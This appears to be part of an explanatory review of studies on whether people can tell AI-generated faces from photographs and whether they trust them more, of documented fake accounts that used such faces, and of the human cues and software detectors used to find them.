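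*AI-Generated Faces are Becoming More Trustworthy*, by Alexis McGuire and colleagues, compared faces made by GANs and diffusion models. Shown a mix of these faces and photographs, 169 people were right 58.4% of the time, according to Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers*. The participants found the diffusion faces less realistic than the older GAN faces.

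ChatGPT's faces were much more convincing. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT 96 of the photographs that Nightingale and Farid had used and asked it to invent a new person for each, with the same background, lighting, sex and ethnicity. They then adjusted the colour, contrast and blur by hand to match the photograph. Their 110 viewers got 43% right, with a d′ of −0.50. White faces alone can hardly account for an effect this large, because only a quarter of the photographs showed White people. With StyleGAN2, the effect did come from White faces alone.

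*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) overgeneralizes in stating that observers "can no longer separate AI-generated portraits from photographs." Some observers can tell them apart for some generators, while others tend to label the generated faces as photographs and the photographs as generated.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Generator | How the researchers chose the generated faces | Right answers without fault training |
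|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | StyleGAN, no truncation | at random | 81.0% |
| Zhou and colleagues | StyleGAN, truncation | at random | 72.4% |
| Nightingale and Farid | StyleGAN2 | removed obvious faults | 48.2% |
| Miller and colleagues | StyleGAN2, White faces | removed obvious faults | about 43% |
| Gray and colleagues, ordinary viewers | StyleGAN3 | picked by hand | 42% (pairs) |
| Kramer and colleagues | ChatGPT | matched to photographs and adjusted | 43% |
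| Ivory and colleagues | Adobe Firefly | removed obvious faults | 65.5% |

Some of the difference across the first five rows probably reflects progress from StyleGAN to StyleGAN3, since StyleGAN2 removed the blobs and the misaligned teeth. But the HYPE test also differs from the later ones in using random faces and screened, paid viewers, both of which raise the score. None of these experiments tested all three versions on the same people.

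Miller and colleagues defend removing faulty faces by arguing that people who use generated faces online do the same. Removing them is reasonable for testing whether a generated face can fool someone, but the results then show less about what the generator usually produces. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) also raises the question of how much the realism that viewers report in diffusion images depends on who picked them.

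The experiments in the table took their photographs from the generator's own training set, except that the 64-pixel test used a similar celebrity set and the ChatGPT and Firefly tests used FFHQ. This makes the StyleGAN tests strict, because viewers can't succeed just by noticing that the two kinds of picture come from different cameras or studios. *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico, 2026) instead took its photographs from the Chicago Face Database, a research collection, and its generated faces from a commercial website. Its 54 viewers got about 65% right, even though all the faces were White and the researchers had removed the colour and hair. Having already seen the faces earlier in the experiment may have helped the viewers, and so may differences between the two collections.

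Viewers in all these tests also knew that they were looking for fakes. Miller and colleagues instead had people rate faces without mentioning that half were generated, and only 44 people, about 7%, guessed that some were. Ivory and colleagues expect detection to be considerably worse outside the laboratory.

### Do people trust generated faces more?

Nightingale and Farid (2022) also found that people trust the generated faces more. In *Synthetic Faces Are More Trustworthy Than Real Faces*, 223 people rated faces from 1 (very untrustworthy) to 7 (very trustworthy). StyleGAN2 faces averaged 4.82 and photographs averaged 4.48.

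The generated faces scored 7.7% higher for trustworthiness than the real ones, but a percentage means little on a scale that starts at 1. The same answers on a scale from 0 to 6 would have given nearly 10%. The difference is about a third of a point, or half a standard deviation. The effect is real, but smaller than the 0.58 points by which women's faces outscored men's. Smiles don't explain it, because Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces say researchers* reports that 65.5% of the real faces were smiling, compared with 58.8% of the generated ones.

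McGuire and colleagues found nearly the same gap in trust with new raters, who scored GAN faces at 4.36 and photographs at 4.03. The diffusion faces scored highest, at 4.70, although people had found them less realistic than the GAN faces, so a high trust score is poor evidence that a face passes for a photograph.

It is also unclear how much a third of a point matters when people have other information. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), evaluators rated job candidates with generated faces 0.13 points more trustworthy than candidates with real ones, and somewhat more hireable. Attractiveness may account for much of this advantage, because in one of the paper's studies the generated faces scored far higher on it (5.75 against 2.99 on a seven-point scale). The evaluators would have interviewed 84.8% of the candidates with generated faces and 82.5% of those with real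 faces, but the difference was not statistically significant.

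## Generated faces on fake accounts, and how they are detected

People who come across a generated face on a social network usually see it small, beside a name and a job title, and have no reason to look for faults. Size alone matters, since viewers in the HYPE test couldn't tell StyleGAN's faces from photographs at 64 × 64 pixels. Realism aside, a newly generated face also protects whoever runs a fake account, because it has no original for a reverse image search to find, as a stolen photograph does.

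### Accounts that investigators caught

The Associated Press story *Experts* (Satter, 2019) exposed a fake LinkedIn profile for "Katie Jones", supposedly a Russia specialist at a Washington think tank. She had 52 connections, including a deputy assistant secretary of state and an economist under consideration for the Federal Reserve. Keir Giles, a real Russia specialist, was the first to flag the profile. Her invitation made him suspicious because a separate espionage operation had recently targeted him, and he thought he should have heard of her if her job were real. Experts who examined the picture pointed to inconsistencies around the eyes, a glow around the hair and smudges on the left cheek. The operator is unknown, though people who reviewed the profile's activity thought it looked like state espionage.

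The profile was gaining connections by March 2019, nine months before StyleGAN2 appeared, so if the face came from the StyleGAN family, it came from the 2018 version. The case is weak evidence of how convincing that version was, because many of the people who accepted the profile's invitations said they routinely accepted strangers, and the economist told the Associated Press that he accepted every request he got.

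In December 2019, Facebook removed 610 accounts, 89 pages, 156 groups and 72 Instagram accounts that promoted The BL, a US-based media company. Gleicher (2019), in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Georgia, Vietnam and the US*, linked the network to the Epoch Media Group, a US media organization, and to people in Vietnam working for it. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) and the analysis firm Graphika studied part of the network and reported dozens of accounts with generated faces, the first large-scale use they knew of (DFRLab, 2019). According to East Idaho News' *Now fake Facebook accounts are using fake faces*, the researchers identified the faces by visual indicators, and the fact-checkers Snopes and Lead Stories had already written about the pictures.

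About 55 million accounts followed the network's pages, and it spent a little under $9.5 million on advertising. Those figures cover the whole network, including authentic accounts, so they don't measure the effect of the few dozen generated faces. According to ETCentric's *Fake Facebook Accounts Used AI-Generated Profile Photos*, Gleicher, Facebook's head of security policy, also said that the generated photos had not made the accounts harder for Facebook's systems to catch, because the systems look at patterns of behaviour.

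Two months later, Twitter verified a candidate for Congress who did not exist. According to CNN's *High School Student Creates Fake 2020 Congressional Candidate, Twitter Verifies The Account*, a 17-year-old student had built "Andrew Walz" a website in about 20 minutes and a Twitter account in five, using a face from thispersondoesnotexist.com. The student, Riley Walz, writes in *This Candidate Does Not Exist* (2020) that the political encyclopedia Ballotpedia listed the candidate around 1 January, and that Twitter added its blue checkmark on 9 February after asking only for a header photo. Nobody noticed that the face was generated, and the hoax came out because Walz went to reporters. But neither organization had asked for identification, so an obscure stock photo might have worked just as well.

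The largest of these collections came from fake salespeople on LinkedIn. In December 2021, a Stanford researcher received a sales pitch there from "Keenan Ramsey", whose photo showed one earring, hair that faded into the background and perfectly centred eyes. Goldstein and DiResta (2022), in *This salesperson does not exist*, describe finding 1,003 profiles with generated faces by following LinkedIn's suggestions of similar profiles and checking companies' staff lists. The profiles listed at least 63 current employers. Marketing firms ran some of them to find customers for clients, and one firm openly advertised "AI-generated avatars".

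The detection company Sensity then checked 975 of the pictures. Its software classified 968 of them as generated with more than 90% confidence, and attributed the overwhelming majority to StyleGAN2. This suggests that the researchers rarely mistook a photograph for a generated face. The check doesn't measure how many generated faces they missed, though Goldstein and DiResta expect there were some.

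The same gap affects every case of this kind, because investigators know only about the accounts that somebody caught, and a flawed face is easier to catch than a good one. Finding a generated face on an account also doesn't show that the face persuaded anyone. *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (Ricker, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Mink and colleagues that comes closer to testing persuasion. It used LinkedIn profiles with generated faces or text, and even participants who knew that fake accounts were present had an acceptance rate of 43%. However, people who accept a request are judging the whole profile, and the Katie Jones case shows that they can do so with little thought.

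### Faults that give a face away

The eyes are the most useful clue when there are several pictures to compare. The generator learned the uniform alignment of the FFHQ photographs, so it puts the eyes at nearly the same pixels every time. Centred eyes in one portrait prove nothing, but when investigators overlay generated pictures from a group of suspicious accounts, the eyes coincide. Cropping or tilting a picture hides this clue, though it can sometimes be recovered. In one operation, Graphika found a face pasted into a collage, and after the researchers re-centred it, its eyes lined up almost exactly with those of four randomly generated faces.

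Reflections in the eyes can reveal that a single picture is generated. In a portrait, both eyes reflect the same lamps and windows, so the bright spots in them should have nearly the same shape. A GAN is trained only to produce images that its discriminator classifies as real, and it doesn't calculate where the light comes from, so the spots may not match. In *Exposing GAN-generated Faces Using Inconsistent Corneal Specular Highlights*, Hu, Li and Lyu (2020) cut out the bright spots, laid one eye's over the other's and divided the overlapping area by the total area covered. If each eye's spots cover 30 pixels and 20 of them coincide, the score is 20/40, or 0.5. FFHQ photographs generally scored clearly higher than StyleGAN2 faces. The method can wrongly flag a photograph if a lamp is very close or its light reaches only one eye, and it doesn't work on eyes without reflections.

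Generated pupils can be misshapen for a similar reason. Real pupils are close to round, but GANs have no built-in knowledge of anatomy. *Eyes Tell All* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2021) found irregular pupils widespread in high-quality generated faces.

Earrings, glasses, collars and backgrounds have more obvious faults than the faces, such as a frame that melts into the cheek or an earring on only one side. This is probably partly because alignment puts the eyes and mouth in the same place in every training photograph, while jewellery and backgrounds vary, so the generator has much less consistent examples of them to learn from. Yang, Singh and Menczer (2024), in *Characteristics and Prevalence of Fake Social Media Profiles with AI-generated Faces*, collected 1,420 Twitter accounts with generated faces and found clear defects in 60.1% of the pictures. The share is probably lower among accounts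 that nobody has found.

Later versions removed some of these clues. According to Hu and colleagues, early StyleGAN faces could be asymmetrical or have eyes of different colours, and StyleGAN2 eliminated both faults. *GAN-generated Faces Detection* (2022) adds that the reflections in early GAN faces were often missing or just a white blob, and that StyleGAN2 largely corrected this too. An attentive viewer therefore had more clues in faces from the 2018 program than in the StyleGAN2 faces used in most of this research.

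### Detectors that learn from examples

Software can also detect generated faces from traces too faint for people to see. Many of these traces come from upsampling, the step in which a generator enlarges a small grid into a bigger one. For example, a row of grey pixels that all have the value 10 can be doubled in length by putting a zero after each pixel, giving 10, 0, 10, 0, and then replacing each zero with half of its left neighbour plus half of its right one. This gives 10 everywhere. But the network learns these fractions in training, and they may come out at 0.48 instead of 0.5. Every second pixel then has the value 9.6, which is slightly darker than its neighbours.

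A real generator enlarges the grid many times and processes it in between, so its traces are less tidy, but they still tend to repeat at regular distances. A Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves, turns this repetition into peaks at particular frequencies.

Different generators use similar enlarging steps, so they might leave similar traces. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now* (2019). They trained a classifier, a neural network that sorts images into real and generated, on 720,000 images, half photographs and half from Progressive GAN. They then tried it on ten other systems. They scored it by average precision, which is 100% if the classifier ranks every generated image above every photograph, and 50% for guessing.

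The classifier scored 96.3% on StyleGAN images, although the only generated images in its training came from StyleGAN's predecessor. When the team blurred or compressed a tenth of the training images, the score rose to 99.6%. The test images showed objects and scenes instead of faces, so these scores don't specifically measure how well the classifier detects StyleGAN's portraits. Its success still shows that StyleGAN was far from the point in Goodfellow's theory where even an ideal discriminator has to guess.

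The same training method worked less well on other kinds of fakes. Blurring and compressing half of the training images raised the detector's score on images from BigGAN, another image generator, from 72.2% to 88.2%, but lowered its score on face-swap deepfakes from 98.2% to 66.3%.

Ricker and colleagues compared software and people on almost equal terms by using FFHQ photographs and StyleGAN2 faces, as Nightingale and Farid had. They measured detectors by AUC, the chance that a random generated face gets a higher score than a random photograph, so guessing would give 0.5. Their own classifier reached 0.9998 on pictures it had not trained on. Nightingale and Farid's untrained viewers classified 48.2% of faces correctly, so a generated face that people mistake for a photograph can evidently still be easy for software to identify.

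That near-perfect score depended on training with images that Twitter had processed. Twitter resizes and compresses profile pictures, so Ricker and colleagues uploaded their training images to Twitter and downloaded them again. Wang and colleagues' classifier, which was not trained this way, scored 0.95 on the original files and 0.73 after Twitter had processed them.

Aniano Porcile, Gindi and colleagues (2023), in *Finding AI-Generated Faces in the Wild*, built a detector for LinkedIn together with Hany Farid. They trained it on 30,000 LinkedIn profile photos and 30,000 faces from six generators, and set it to flag 0.5% of real photos by mistake. At that setting, it caught the following shares of generated faces:

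| Source of the faces | Used in training | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | yes | 98.9% |
| StyleGAN2 | yes | 99.5% |
| StyleGAN3 | yes | 99.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 1 | yes | 93.3% |
| generated.photos, a website selling GAN faces | no | 95.4% |
| Midjourney, a text-to-image service | no | 19.4% |

This detector caught faces from all three StyleGAN versions about equally easily, even though improvements in the later versions made their faces more convincing to people. The real photos came from LinkedIn rather than FFHQ, and differences between the two collections may have made the task easier.

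The detector seems to rely partly on the structure of the face, because turning the test pictures upside down lowered the share of generated faces it caught from 98.0% to 77.7%. This may be why it worked fairly well on degraded pictures. It caught 88.0% after fairly heavy JPEG compression, and a version trained on pictures of 128 × 128 pixels caught 91.9%, though the share fell to 44.1% at 32 × 32 pixels. A rival detector that looks for Fourier traces caught only 23.8% at the same false-alarm rate, although its makers had reported 90% on their own data.

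### Counting generated faces on Twitter

When generated faces are rare, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can flag mostly genuine accounts. Suppose that one account in a thousand has a generated face, and that a detector catches 99% of generated faces and wrongly flags 1% of genuine photographs. Among 100,000 accounts, it would flag 99 of the 100 with generated faces and 999 of the 99,900 genuine ones. About 91% of the 1,098 flagged accounts would be genuine, so a company that suspended all of them would mostly be suspending real people.

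Yang and colleagues ran into this problem when they estimated how common generated faces were on Twitter. Their sample was 254,275 users who posted on 1 June 2023. For each picture with exactly one face, they measured how far the eyes were from the usual position in GAN faces:

$$d = \frac{\lVert l - l_{\text{GAN}} \rVert + \lVert r - r_{\text{GAN}} \rVert}{2\sqrt{2}}$$

Here $l$ and $r$ are the positions of the left and right eye, on a scale where the picture is 1 wide and 1 high, and $l_{\text{GAN}}$ and $r_{\text{GAN}}$ are the usual positions. The researchers kept every picture with $d$ below 0.02, which in a picture of 400 × 400 pixels allows each eye to be about 11 pixels off on average. The rule caught 99.4% of the generated faces they already knew and flagged 1,181 pictures in the sample. Two of the researchers looked through these and agreed that 54 were very likely generated and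 that 113 were at least likely to be. At least nine in ten flagged pictures were therefore probably genuine or too uncertain to count. These counts give a prevalence of 0.021% to 0.044%, which Yang and colleagues treat as a lower bound.

Ricker and colleagues ran their classifier on 14,989,385 profile pictures from accounts that posted between 7 and 15 March 2023. It flagged 7,723 of them, or 0.052%, as generated. To estimate its error rates, they checked by hand the 1,000 highest-scoring pictures from a random tenth of the collection. They estimated that the classifier missed about 3% of generated faces and that 1.4% of the pictures it flagged were real. If so, it wrongly flagged only about one picture in 140,000. When generated faces are this rare, the rate has to be roughly that low for nearly all the flagged pictures to be generated. The true error rates are probably somewhat higher,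 because the researchers left out 90 pictures that they couldn't decide on.

The accounts looked much more like spam than carefully built personas. More than half were created in 2023, so they were less than eleven weeks old at the time. Nine months later, Twitter had suspended 52% of them, compared with 5% of a sample of other accounts. One network posted meaningless strings of words with links and the same Chinese hashtag, and others advertised cryptocurrency giveaways, pornography and escort services. Politics was more prominent among the surviving accounts. In a sample of 1,000 still active in early 2024, 36.1% were mainly about politics and 33.1% about finance, mostly cryptocurrency.

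A single spam network can noticeably shift such an estimate. About a quarter of the 7,723 accounts (1,996) had exactly 106 followers, and Ricker and colleagues traced them to one large cluster. Without these accounts, the share would have been about 0.038%, within the range that Yang and colleagues found in June. Both studies looked only for StyleGAN2-type faces on accounts posting at the time, so they give a poor estimate of how common generated faces of all kinds were.

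### The move to newer generators

Some operators have since switched to text-to-image systems. DFRLab's *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns* (2025) describes a network that used a mix of GAN faces and pictures of women in front of landmarks to promote the president of the 2023 climate summit in the United Arab Emirates. The Israeli marketing firm STOIC used GAN faces in a campaign aimed at Americans and Canadians, while a second operation, probably by the same group, used portraits from diffusion models on more than 100 accounts.

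These are individual cases, not counts. DFRLab states that diffusion images have overtaken GAN images, but it gives no figures. Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, which has made the earlier surveys hard to repeat.

Several of the older clues no longer work after the switch to text-to-image systems, which handle glasses and backgrounds better and don't place the eyes at fixed points. DFRLab's investigators looked instead for misspelled words, malformed hands, irregular fabric patterns and skin that was too even. They also compared accounts with one another. Midjourney produces four pictures at a time, and the same man appeared with small variations on several of the accounts linked to STOIC.

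Operators of fake accounts don't always seem to need a perfect face. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* found that influence operations now use AI tools to invent personas, and that the results are often low-quality but easy to produce in bulk. On Facebook, fake accounts promoting a pro-Kremlin party in Moldova used portraits from the image generator DALL-E 2 with its watermark still visible in the corner.
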